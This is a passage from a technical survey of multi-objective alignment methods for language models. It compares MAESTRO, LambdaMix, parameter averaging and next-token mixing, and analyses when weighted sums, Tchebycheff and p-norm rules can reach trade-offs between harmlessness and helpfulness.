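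Karouzos and Aletras adapted MOC to GRPO and tested it on four models. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it did worse than the untrained base model for two of the four. With Qwen3-4B, its hypervolume was 0.527, compared with 0.620 for the base model. On maths problems with formatting instructions, it beat the base model for all four. Both scores in that task run from 0 to 1, as the shares do, so the matching penalty makes more sense there. These results fit the objection about scale, although the adaptation to GRPO could also have caused the failures.

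### Which weightings to train on

MO-ODPO draws weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over positive weights that sum to 1. With two objectives and a concentration of 1, every weighting is equally likely. With a concentration of 5, about 47% of draws give both objectives a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and only 0.2% give one of them a weight above 0.9. With a concentration of 0.5, the figures are 13% and 41%.

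The best concentration depends on the task. On HH-RLHF, Gupta and colleagues found that a low value made the model either helpful or harmless, with little in between, and a higher value gave better control. On summaries, a higher value clustered all the responses around one trade-off. Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal between pairs of objectives. A concentration of 5 worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness, and lowering it to 0.5 restored that front.

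Maximising average reward can also worsen results for a minority of weightings. If 10% of the drawn weightings are hard to serve, training will favour a change that lowers the weighted reward by one point at those weightings and raises it by one point at the rest, because the average rises by 0.8 points.

MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. It gives each objective its own concentration $\alpha_i$, starting at 1. Before every model update, it draws eight weightings, has the model respond to a prompt with each, and computes

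$$g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j - \bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}.$$

Here $R_j$ is the score of response $j$, $\bar R$ is the average score and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If the draws that favour objective $i$ tend to score below average, $g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ grows, so later draws favour that objective more often. MAESTRO then draws 64 weightings from the new distribution for an ordinary PPO update.

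$R_j$ uses each response's approximate rank within the batch instead of its raw rewards, so that the reward with the larger scale does not dominate. Rescaling the rewards to a known range worked about as well, so the main advantage of ranks is that the developer does not need to find that range.

A weighting can score poorly even when the model is perfect, because weighted sums are usually lower for compromises. Among the four invented models at the start, the best available sum was 1.82 at (0.9, 0.1), 1.74 at (0.1, 0.9) and only 1.35 at the even weighting. MAESTRO may therefore keep training the model on compromises that it already handles well. The ideal signal would be the shortfall from the best possible model at each weighting, but estimating it would require the separate training runs that the method is supposed to replace. Lee and colleagues call the update a heuristic and rely on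 experiments to support it.

In experiments on HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's adaptive distribution outperformed fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its front was as wide as the one from the best fixed value and somewhat better throughout. For humour and helpfulness, its advantage was much larger. The fixed value that was best for one pair was worst for the other, so the main practical benefit may be that developers no longer have to search for the right value for each pair.

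### How MAESTRO compares

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with every method and measured hypervolume over five seeds. The first two columns are for BeaverTails, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Humour, helpfulness | Summary quality, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.478 ± 0.111 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.470 ± 0.026 |
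| Rewarded soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.923 ± 0.024 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.790 ± 0.019 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.321 ± 0.035 |

MAESTRO's lead on BeaverTails is several times the variation between seeds. On summaries, it is effectively tied with Bone Soups. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume on summaries but the highest mean inner product, at 0.670, followed by Bone Soups at 0.645 and MAESTRO at 0.604.

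On BeaverTails, MAESTRO mainly helps users whom the other methods serve badly. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the weighted sum at the worst-served weighting is 0.76 for MAESTRO and 0.41 for Bone Soups. The order reverses at the best-served weighting, with 1.92 for MAESTRO, 2.41 for Bone Soups and 2.33 for rewarded soups. These figures were calculated by adding the published gap between the best- and worst-served weightings to the worst-served score. The same reversal occurs for humour and helpfulness. The best-served users are probably those who care about only one objective, since the weighted sums are highest near the extremes, and an expert is still the better choice for them. This trade-off is to be expected because MAESTRO shifts its training towards the hardest weightings.

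Bone Soups probably deserves a higher score than it has here. Lee and colleagues left out its extrapolation step, which moves the averaged model further from its starting point, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. This is a fair reason, but the step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness in the original experiments, and they could have tuned it on a clean validation set. They also fixed the skew at 0.7. The original work had favoured 0.6, but the front collapsed at that value.

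No Panacea code would run in their setup, so they reimplemented the method and tried three learning rates, which is more tuning than many baselines get. Panacea performed worse than rewarded soups, the reverse of the original finding, but this may still be due to the reimplementation.

The most important comparison is with models trained separately for each of the eleven weightings, which Lee and colleagues report only as a plot. In it, MAESTRO's front matches or exceeds that of the separate models. The hypervolume table omits these models, so the margin and its variation between seeds are unknown. Where MAESTRO is ahead, the separate models must have stopped short of their optimum or stayed closer to the reference model.

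The KL penalty also makes it harder for a conditioned model to learn behaviour that should be the same at every weighting. With two rewards, each counts at only half strength on average for this shared behaviour, while the penalty stays at full strength. The authors therefore tried dividing the penalty by the number of objectives, and the fronts improved. They also loosened another limit on the KL divergence in those runs, so the gain may come from letting the model move further from the reference model.

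MAESTRO can follow some weightings that include an objective it never trained on. A model trained for harmlessness and helpfulness traced most of a front for humour and helpfulness when only the prompt changed, and the reverse also worked. The trained models' scores ranged four to five times as widely as the starting model's did with the same prompts. Both pairs included helpfulness, though, so only one objective was new in each test, and the prompt described it.

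### Re-scoring with unseen reward models

Lee and colleagues checked whether the methods had merely exploited their reward models by scoring the same responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC's front fell far inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. These scores are stronger evidence for MAESTRO than the hypervolumes alone, although reward models can share errors if they learned from similar human judgments.

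The test also exposed the faulty harmlessness reward on HH-RLHF, which rewards refusing innocent questions. Once harmlessness had more weight than helpfulness, increasing its weight further lowered the new scores on both objectives, though the original scorer showed a trade-off there. Every method has this problem because they all trained on the same reward, and better coverage of the weightings cannot fix it. The re-scored fronts are easier to trust on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually appropriate.

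### A pair with almost no trade-off

When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and the separately trained models spread out only slightly. They attribute this to how little the new reward conflicts with the faithfulness reward: the two rank summaries almost independently, agreeing on 43.8% of pairs.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the original pair agreed on 43.6%, practically the same, yet its scores varied far more with the weighting. Independent rewards can also leave a real trade-off when a penalty limits how far the model can move. If two rewards were independent and normally distributed with equal spread under the reference model, the exact solution would raise each average in proportion to its weight, and the scores would run along a straight line from one extreme to the other.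 The collapse may have more to do with how much either reward could still improve, or with one reward having a much larger scale.

### LambdaMix

LambdaMix combines the adapter mixture with GRPO. For each prompt, the mixed model generates eight responses. The method standardises each reward across those eight, combines the results according to the weighting, and standardises the sums again across the batch. Standardising each reward keeps one with a large scale from dominating, but it can magnify tiny differences when all eight responses score nearly the same on an objective.

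The training weightings come from a schedule built on four points: the two extremes, the even weighting and one random draw. All four start at the even weighting and then move apart. According to the formula, the two that move toward the extremes give one objective more than 99% of the weight after about 40 of the 500 updates. From then on, roughly half the training takes place at the extremes and a quarter at the even weighting. LambdaMix therefore gets most other weightings by interpolating between adapters, as parameter averaging does, but its adapters have also been trained together at the even weighting.

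Karouzos and Aletras tested models on three tasks: answering 1,354 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts helpfully and harmlessly, solving 300 maths problems while obeying two formatting instructions, such as a word limit, and rewriting comments to reveal less about the writer while keeping their wording. The table gives hypervolumes. "Separate models" means the better of two sets of five models, one trained with GRPO and the other with GDPO, a GRPO variant that standardises each reward first.

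| Task and base model | LambdaMix | Prompt conditioning | HoE | Parameter averaging | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.784 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.756 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.414 | 0.450 |
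| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.581 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.695 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.830 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.332 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.426 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.353 | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.441 |

On the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix averages 5.50 for helpfulness and 8.62 for harmlessness at the weighting (0.4, 0.6), both higher than any baseline reached at any setting. At the even weighting, it scores 5.59 and 8.49, higher than all ten separately trained models on both objectives. The GDPO model for that same weighting, which is the best comparison, scores 5.04 and 7.75.

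Control is weaker on the small Qwen model. Average harmlessness varied by only 0.32, barely more than the 0.30 for MOC, and it fell three times when its share of the weighting rose.

HoE, which routes between separately trained adapters, is ahead on Olmo in both tasks. It used three times as many training responses as LambdaMix, and Olmo started well behind the Qwen models, so the extra training may have made the difference. In the Olmo safety results, the rows for parameter averaging and GDPO cannot describe the same pair of experts. Parameter averaging starts from two of the five GDPO models, so those five should cover at least as wide a range as the averaged models. But mean helpfulness varied by 2.95 across the averaged models and by 0.53 across the five GDPO models.

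Standardising each reward improved hypervolume on the safety task for all four models but lowered it for two of the four on maths and for both on rewriting. On rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix has the best result (0.438) without standardisation but falls behind HoE, parameter averaging and the separate models with it. Choosing the better version after seeing the test results overstates the method's performance, since a developer would have to choose using validation data.

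### How strong LambdaMix's baselines were

Much of LambdaMix's advantage over per-weighting training appears even when it trains for only one weighting. On the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, the version trained only for the even weighting had a hypervolume of 0.820, while all five GDPO models together had 0.741. That gap is about 60% of the full method's lead over the separate models. By design, this version has the same goal as the GDPO model for the even weighting, but it uses two adapters instead of one. The separate models were evidently some way from their optimum.

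The adapters' starting values are one possible reason. LambdaMix fills one matrix of each adapter with random numbers of typical size 0.2. In their version of Panacea, Karouzos and Aletras used numbers of typical size 0.02 and started the scale of the weighting term at zero. All the methods used a learning rate of one millionth. At that rate, 500 updates can move a parameter by roughly 0.0005 at most, so Panacea's weighting term could barely grow. Consistent with this explanation, Panacea's hypervolume on the safety task was within 0.013 of the untrained model's on all four base models. These results are therefore weak evidence of how Panacea would perform with a suitable learning rate.

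The weak result for prompt conditioning is also hard to reconcile with MAESTRO, where prompt conditioning worked. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Karouzos and Aletras identified the objectives only by labels such as "pku_helpfulness", whereas Lee and colleagues described each one and found that removing the descriptions narrowed the front at the extremes. MAESTRO also used a learning rate ten times higher and adapted the weightings it trained on. Neither group tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether LambdaMix's adapter mixture would still outperform a well-trained prompt-conditioned model.

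Neither study includes MOD, the standard form of next-token mixing. Karouzos and Aletras tested PRISM, which also mixes next-token probabilities, but their version hardly improved on the base models in the safety task and did worse than two of them. It therefore remains open whether a conditioned model produces better trade-offs than mixing well-trained experts.

### What training costs

The two studies measure computing requirements differently. The GPU hours below come from Lee and colleagues' experiments on harmlessness and helpfulness with BeaverTails. The other columns come from Karouzos and Aletras's experiments with Qwen3.5-9B.

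| Method | GPU hours | Training responses | Adapter parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 101.94 (eleven) | 160,000 (five) | 33.1 million (five) |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | – | – |
| HoE | – | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| RiC | 20.12 | – | – |
| Panacea | 20.37 | – | – |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | – | – |
| Prompt conditioning with GRPO | – | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
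| LambdaMix | – | 32,000 | 13.2 million |

Each of the eleven separate models took about 9.3 GPU hours to train, and MAESTRO covers every weighting in slightly less than that. With two objectives, rewarded soups need two such runs, so MAESTRO uses about half as many GPU hours. Rewarded soups need more runs as objectives are added, while MAESTRO still needs one. Lee and colleagues don't report GPU hours for three objectives, so it is unclear whether that one run has to be longer.

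The figures cover only the final training runs. Panacea's figure excludes the search over learning rates, and MO-ODPO would need a similar search for the concentration of its training weightings. MAESTRO removes the search for a concentration but adds an adjustment speed, which its authors set to 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.

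## Which trade-offs weighted sums cannot reach

Most of the methods described so far either train on a weighted sum of the rewards or approximate the result. Even with perfect training, a weighted sum can miss some good trade-offs. How much this matters depends on whether users care about average scores or about individual responses.

### Supported points

Suppose every attainable combination of scores is plotted with harmlessness $a$ on the horizontal axis and helpfulness $b$ on the vertical. For a weighting $(w_1, w_2)$, the points with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on the straight line $w_1 a + w_2 b = c$, and a higher $c$ moves the line outward. If the point $p$ has the highest weighted sum, no attainable point lies beyond the line through $p$. A line that touches a set and has the whole set on one side is called a supporting line, and $p$ is called a supported point.

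The converse also holds. If $p$ has a supporting line with non-negative coefficients and no attainable point lies beyond it, dividing the coefficients by their sum gives weights for which no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than $p$. Weighted sums can therefore select exactly the supported points.

Suppose a model can respond to a risky question in three ways, with invented (harmlessness, helpfulness) scores of P = (1, 0) for a refusal, Q = (0, 1) for a full answer and R = (0.4, 0.4) for a cautious answer. Neither P nor Q dominates R, since each is worse than R on one objective. At the weighting $(w, 1-w)$, the weighted sums are $w$ for P, $1-w$ for Q and 0.4 for R. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so R never has the highest weighted sum.

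If R scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would win whenever $w$ was between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.52 on both, it would win only between 0.48 and 0.52. A grid of six evenly spaced weightings has none in that range, so it would miss R even though R is supported.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why weighted sums reach all parts of a front only if it has no dents like the one at R. They call a front without dents convex, though some papers on maximisation call the same shape concave. The limit also applies when a system generates several candidate responses and picks one. *DARC* (2026), which trades a response's estimated value against a measure of risk, proves that its choice matches that of some weighted sum only when the chosen response is a supported point.

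### Uneven spacing on a front without dents

Evenly spaced weightings in a weighted sum also need not produce evenly spaced points, a weakness already mentioned in connection with HaM. Das and Dennis pointed this out in a 1998 paper, and it can happen even when the front has no dents. On a front shaped like a quarter circle, for example, weightings 0.1 apart give points about 6° apart at the ends and 11° apart in the middle.

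Differences in scale make this much worse. If the first reward has five times the range of the second, raising the first reward's weight from 0 to 0.1 covers 49% of its range, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 covers only 0.02%. A developer who tests eleven weightings could find most of the models near one end of the front.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, work out how fast the point moves along the front as the weighting changes. For a single prompt and two rewards, with the usual KL penalty subtracted from both objectives, the speed is

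$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi^*_w}\big[r_1(x,y) - r_2(x,y)\big].$$

The variance is large when the model splits its probability between responses that score well on different objectives. Once the model puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response, the variance is small and changing the weighting has little effect.

Their method measures the distances between neighbouring points, chooses new weightings that should make these distances equal, and continues training from the existing models. They tested it on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using six weightings of quality and faithfulness. The longest gap between neighbouring points was 5.9 times the shortest with even weightings, and 2.9 times after the correction. The 2.9 ratio varied a lot between small batches of test prompts, but a steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps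 divided by their mean, also fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume rose only from 3.76 to 4.03.

### Why randomising removes the dents

A model that refuses half the time and answers in full the other half has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats R on both objectives. In general, if two models have average scores $p$ and $q$, using the first with probability $\alpha$ and the second otherwise gives average scores of $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q$. The attainable set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

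Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set is supported. The score combinations that beat a front point $p$ on every objective form a convex region that extends up and to the right without limit and contains no attainable point. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, so some line through $p$ has the attainable set on one side and the better combinations on the other. Its coefficients cannot be negative, because some of the better combinations would then fall on the same side as the attainable set.

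A language model can do this without an external coin, because it already draws its tokens at random. One model reproduces a lottery between several others if its next-token probabilities are

$$\pi(s\,|\,x,y_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_m \alpha_m\, \pi_m(y_{<t}|x)\, \pi_m(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\sum_m \alpha_m\, \pi_m(y_{<t}|x)}.$$

Each expert's influence depends on how likely it was to write the text so far. Once the response has begun like a refusal, the model continues almost entirely as the harmlessness expert would.

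Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. They show that the attainable set is convex if the policy (the rule that picks each action) may randomise, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weighting. For more than a decade, researchers had believed that the set could have an irregular shape, and had blamed weighted sums for missing parts of the front. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, add that for tasks of fixed length the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Panacea's proof that its conditioned model can recover the whole front uses a similar convexity argument.

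### Where language models depart from the theory

These proofs assume that only average scores matter, that the policy can randomise freely, that the set of available models includes every mixture of its members, and that training finds the best model for each weighting. All four assumptions can fail for language models.

Someone who asks a single risky question may well prefer the cautious answer R to an even chance of getting a refusal or a full answer, but a system that picks the response with the highest weighted sum will never give R.

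Deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, rules out the coin toss. Qiu and colleagues prove that some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies may not be best for any weighting. This matters less for averages over many prompts. If 2,000 prompts all offered P, Q and R, a deterministic model could refuse 1,000 of them and fully answer the rest, which again averages (0.5, 0.5). Real prompts also differ in how much helpfulness a safer response loses, so their responses would switch at different weightings and the averages would change gradually, although the dent remains for each individual prompt.

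A model with limited trainable parameters, such as a small adapter, may also be unable to express a mixture, even though the formula above describes a valid language model. A single conditioned model has a harder task because it has to cover every weighting with the same parameters. If the best behaviour changes abruptly at some weighting, a network that responds smoothly to its input will blur the change.

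Finally, convexity guarantees that a suitable weighting exists for every point on the front, but training with that weighting can still get stuck or stop early. A gap in a measured front could come from any of these causes, so it does not by itself show that weighted sums cannot reach the missing points.

### How the penalty can dent a measured front

The KL penalty is another possible cause, because it is part of the training objective but researchers usually plot only the rewards. Suppose the reference model gives a vague reply, which scores (0, 0), 98% of the time, and gives P and Q 1% of the time each. At $\beta$ = 0.2, the exact solutions for the two extreme weightings score about (0.60, 0.00) and (0.00, 0.60). The table compares the exact solution for the even weighting with a coin toss between these two solutions.

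| Model | Average scores | Weighted sum | Weighted sum minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, even weighting | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Coin toss between the experts | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.30 | −0.04 |

On a plot of the rewards, the exact solution is well inside the line between the experts, even though training worked perfectly. At the even weighting, P and Q each have a weighted reward of only 0.5, so moving away from the vague reply gains less than it does for either expert. The coin toss has higher rewards because it is much further from the reference model.

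This is consistent with the convexity result. The models whose KL divergence is below a given limit form a convex set, and so do their average scores. The three models in the example have different divergences, so their scores do not trace the front for any one limit. A dent in a plot of rewards is hard to interpret unless the plot also shows each model's divergence.

### Coverage and control

A method has full coverage if each point on the front has a weighting that produces it. Full coverage doesn't guarantee control, because users also need to be able to find the point they want by adjusting the weighting.

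If a model can randomise between P and Q, the front is a straight line, as in the extreme case described for HaM. Under even weighting, every point on the line has the same weighted sum, while any other weighting selects one of the ends. Every point is therefore optimal for some weighting, but a user cannot use the weights to request a refusal rate of 30%.

Lu, Herman and Yu find the same problem in a small example. Nearly all weightings select a corner of the attainable set, where the policy is deterministic, but most of the front lies between the corners. Even a developer who knew the exact weighting for a flat stretch of the front could not rely on it, because a tiny error in the weighting would select a corner instead.

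They solve this by adding a strongly concave term to the rewards, such as the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy is more random. Each weighting then has exactly one best point, which moves continuously as the weighting changes. The KL penalty in alignment training has the same effect. Jiang, Huang and Chen show that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum with this penalty reaches the whole front if the scores on that front also include the penalty.

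The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, determines how much control it provides. If the reference model refuses half the time and answers in full the other half, the exact solution refuses with probability $\sigma((2w-1)/\beta)$, where $w$ is the weight on harmlessness.

| Weight on harmlessness | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 55% | 88% |
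| 0.6 | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 100% | 100% |

A strong penalty gives fine control but keeps the refusal rate between 12% and 88%. With a weak penalty, users can reach both extremes, but nearly all the change happens at weights close to even. Lu, Herman and Yu saw a similar trade-off on a simulated hopping robot. Increasing the entropy term made training faster and more stable, but the largest value they tried lowered the final reward.

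Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible scores. They recommend it because changing the weights can select different points on a flat stretch of the front.

### Evidence on the shape of real fronts

Some tasks do have dents. In the submarine game that Shah and Jeewa used, training on weighted sums found only two of the ten optimal routes, and a Tchebycheff rule found three. Yet choosing randomly between two routes beats at least some of the missing ones on average. One missing route has a treasure score of 6.78 and a time score of −7.46. Taking the richest route 33% of the time and the nearest one otherwise gives the same average treasure with a better time score, about −3.5. The missing routes matter to someone who will play once and wants a medium-sized treasure for certain, but not to someone who cares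 about the average over many games.

Shah and Jeewa also tested a larger game with three objectives, in which an agent collects coloured shapes from four rooms. The game's true front is unknown. The weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71.4 and twelve non-dominated solutions, against 49 and nine for the Chebyshev rule. The Chebyshev rule can in theory reach concave parts of a front, but this evidently does not guarantee a better front in practice.

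*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of city-planning problems whose fronts can be designed to have dents and gaps. It tests four methods that train a single conditioned model. On a problem with a smooth front, the best method reached the full hypervolume of the ideal front. On the two hardest problems with dented fronts, the best results were 28% and 30% of the ideal hypervolume. These problems also give no reward for some objectives until production passes a threshold, which makes them hard to learn whatever the shape of the front. The best method on both used a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization, so weighted sums alone do not explain the low scores.

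*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trained networks that edit other networks to reduce bias, using both a weighted sum and a method that makes no assumption about convexity. On census data, the two methods produced similar fronts, with little sign of a non-convex region that the weighted sum missed. The second method needed fewer preference settings to cover much of the front, which suggests that with weighted sums, controlling which trade-off they produced was more difficult in this task than covering the front.

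No published experiment appears to demonstrate a dent for language models, although many papers mention the possibility. A convincing test would train a model with a different rule and compare it with the weighted-sum models on either side of it, all at about the same KL divergence. If the new model's scores fell inside the line between its neighbours and no single weighted-sum model dominated them, that would be evidence of a dent. Scores outside the line would instead mean a fault in the training or the choice of weightings, because a weighted-sum run at the right weighting should have done at least as well. The test would need several training runs, since an apparent shallow dent could easily be noise.

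### What next-token mixing inherits

With perfect experts and exact computation, next-token mixing gives the best model for a penalised weighted sum, so it has the same limits as weighted sums. If the reference model gives P, Q and R equal probability, exact mixing at the even weighting lowers R's probability from 33% to 16% at $\beta$ = 0.1 and to 6% at $\beta$ = 0.05. Other weightings favour R even less.

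In the earlier example where mixing favoured the compromise, the one-sided responses scored (2, 0) and (0, 2). The compromise scored (1.2, 1.2), which lies above the line joining those two points. If it had scored 0.9 on both, mixing would have made it less likely than either extreme. Next-token mixing therefore finds compromises that neither expert ranks first, but only if their weighted reward is high enough.

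MOD also decodes deterministically, so a small change in the weighting can switch the response to a single prompt from a refusal to a full answer, with no intermediate response. These jumps don't show up in averages over many prompts.

### Random routing as a baseline

The lottery used as a yardstick for parameter averaging and next-token mixing is also a practical method. For each prompt, it picks one expert at random, with the user's weights as the probabilities, and runs only that expert. It needs no further training once the experts exist, and its expected scores are weighted averages of the experts' scores, so including it in a comparison takes no extra experiments.

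Random routing reaches every point on the straight line between two experts, and evenly spaced weightings give evenly spaced points. A more elaborate method should at least beat this line, since otherwise its averages are no better than those of random routing. But with Shi and colleagues' experts, parameter averaging fell below the line at some weightings.

A developer can also split requests between neighbouring points on any method's front, which fills in the sections where the front curves inward, though only for average scores. This takes few models, because mixing at most $K$ deterministic policies can attain any Pareto-optimal trade-off between $K$ objectives, according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

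The comparison has to account for the KL penalty, as the example with the vague replies shows. Random routing has a KL divergence no higher than the average of the experts' divergences, but its divergence can still be far higher than that of a model trained for the compromise. A method with lower rewards than random routing may therefore be better once the penalty is included.

Random routing also works poorly for many purposes, because every response comes from one extreme or the other. Users can exploit the randomness by repeating a request. If a harmful request has a 30% chance of reaching the helpfulness expert, a user who sends it three times has a 66% chance of reaching that expert at least once. Assigning each user permanently to one expert would prevent this, but then no user would get a compromise between the two.

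## Combining rewards by rules other than a weighted sum

No weighted sum selects the cautious answer R = (0.4, 0.4) over both the refusal P = (1, 0) and the full answer Q = (0, 1). Rules that give more importance to whichever objective is doing worst can select R, but only if the developer applies them to individual responses instead of average scores.

### Four rules

Tchebycheff scalarization starts from an ideal point $z$, which lists the best possible score on each objective. It multiplies the shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight, then minimises the largest result:

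$$\max_m\; w_m\,(z_m - J_m).$$

With an ideal point of (1, 1) and even weights, P and Q each fall short by 1 on one objective, which gives each a value of 0.5. R falls short by 0.6 on both, which gives it a value of 0.3. Lower is better, so R is the best of the three, as it is for any weight on harmlessness between 0.375 and 0.625.

Qiu and colleagues prove that this rule can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones. However, it can give a response the same value as one that dominates it. For example, a response with scores of (0.4, 0.6) dominates R, but both have a value of 0.3 because the rule counts only the largest weighted shortfall.

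The smooth version breaks such ties by letting every objective have some influence:

$$\mu \log \sum_m \exp\!\left(\frac{w_m\,(z_m - J_m)}{\mu}\right).$$

The smooth rule is nearly the same as the original rule when $\mu$ is close to zero, and ranks results as a weighted sum would when $\mu$ is very large. In the example, R wins at the even weighting only if $\mu$ is below about 0.61. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that if the attainable average scores form a polytope, each positive weighting has exactly one best combination of scores under the smooth rule, and these combinations together make up the whole front.

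Weighted $p$-norms also connect the two extremes. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats the weighted sum and Tchebycheff as members of one family, in which a developer raises the weighted shortfalls to the power $p$, adds them and takes the $p$-th root. At $p = 1$ this is a weighted sum, and at $p = \infty$ it is Tchebycheff. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a version that needs no ideal point. It works on the scores themselves, which must not be negative:

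$$\Big(\sum_m w_m\, J_m^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

Higher values are now better, and lowering $p$ makes low scores count for more. At the even weighting, R's value is 0.4 for every $p$, while the values of P and Q fall from 0.5 at $p = 1$ to 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. R overtakes them when $p$ falls below about 0.76.

As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the combined reward depends only on the lowest score, and the weights have no effect. This is the minimum rule, which maximises $\min_m J_m$.

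### Average scores or individual responses

A developer can apply a rule to a model's average scores, or apply it to each response and then average the results. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it does for the other rules. The table uses equal weights to compare R with a model that gives P half the time and Q the other half.

| Rule | R, either way | Half P, half Q: rule applied to averages | Half P, half Q: rule applied to each response |
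|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $p$-norm, $p = 0.5$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tchebycheff (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Every rule ranks the coin toss above R when applied to average scores. If a model can randomise freely, the front of average scores does not curve inward, so weighted sums can reach every point on it that nonlinear rules can.

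These rules can still make the front easier to navigate. On the straight front between P and Q, the Tchebycheff rule with an ideal point of (1, 1) selects the model whose refusal rate equals the weight on harmlessness. A user can therefore get a refusal rate of 30% by setting that weight to 0.3, which a weighted sum doesn't allow.

A nonlinear rule applied to each response, such as taking the lower of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, defines a new reward. Ordinary RLHF can train on that reward, and the result will favour R. This is the better choice for someone who asks one risky question and wants a balanced answer.

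A third option is to average each reward over the possible responses to a prompt, then apply the rule to that prompt's averages. This stops the model from making up for refusing one prompt by answering another without caution, but choosing between two responses to the same prompt by coin toss still scores higher than R.

### Why next-token mixing cannot apply these rules directly

Multiplying the experts' probabilities adds their log probabilities, and therefore their rewards. With fixed shares, the result is always a weighted sum.

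Recovering the rewards from the experts and combining them differently does not work either. The experts' probabilities determine each reward only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. Rescaling the probabilities removes these constants from a weighted sum, but in a minimum they can change which objective looks worse. Suppose they raise every apparent harmlessness score by 1. P, Q and R then appear to score (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.4), and the minimum rule picks Q.

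Applying the minimum to one token at a time causes another error. If the first half of a response adds 1 to harmlessness and takes 1 from helpfulness, and the second half does the reverse, both rewards total 0, so their minimum is 0. But the minimum for each half is −1, and the two minimums add up to −2.

Rules for average scores are easier to handle, because the lowest of several scores is also the smallest weighted average of them:

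$$\max_\pi \min_m J_m(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \max_\pi \min_w \sum_m w_m J_m(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is a game in which the model tries to raise the weighted sum and an opponent picks the weighting that makes it lowest. A standard theorem on such games allows the maximum and minimum to swap places. The best model for the minimum rule is therefore also the best model for a weighted sum at one particular weighting, the worst-case weighting. Mixing could produce that model if the developer knew which weighting to use. (MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, also shifts towards badly served weightings, but it does so to train one model for all of them, and its rewards are still weighted sums.)

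### Projection optimisation

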